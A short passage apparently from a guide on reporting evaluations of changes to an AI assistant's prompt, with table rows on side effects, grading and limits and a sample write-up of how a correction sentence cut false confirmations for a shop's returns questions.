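| Side effects | The measures and margins set in advance, and the results, including refusals and unfinished runs |
| Grading | The judge's version and prompt, and its agreement with human labels for both versions of the system |
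| Limits | Models, domains, languages and kinds of conversation that the test did not cover |

The results for the shop's correction sentence could read: "On one model version and 200 short English questions about returning electronics, the sentence reduced false confirmations from 20% to 9%, a drop of 11 points (95% interval 5.5 to 16.5). Full answers fell by an estimated 2 points, but we could not rule out a drop of 6. We did not test the backup model, long conversations or phone transcripts."
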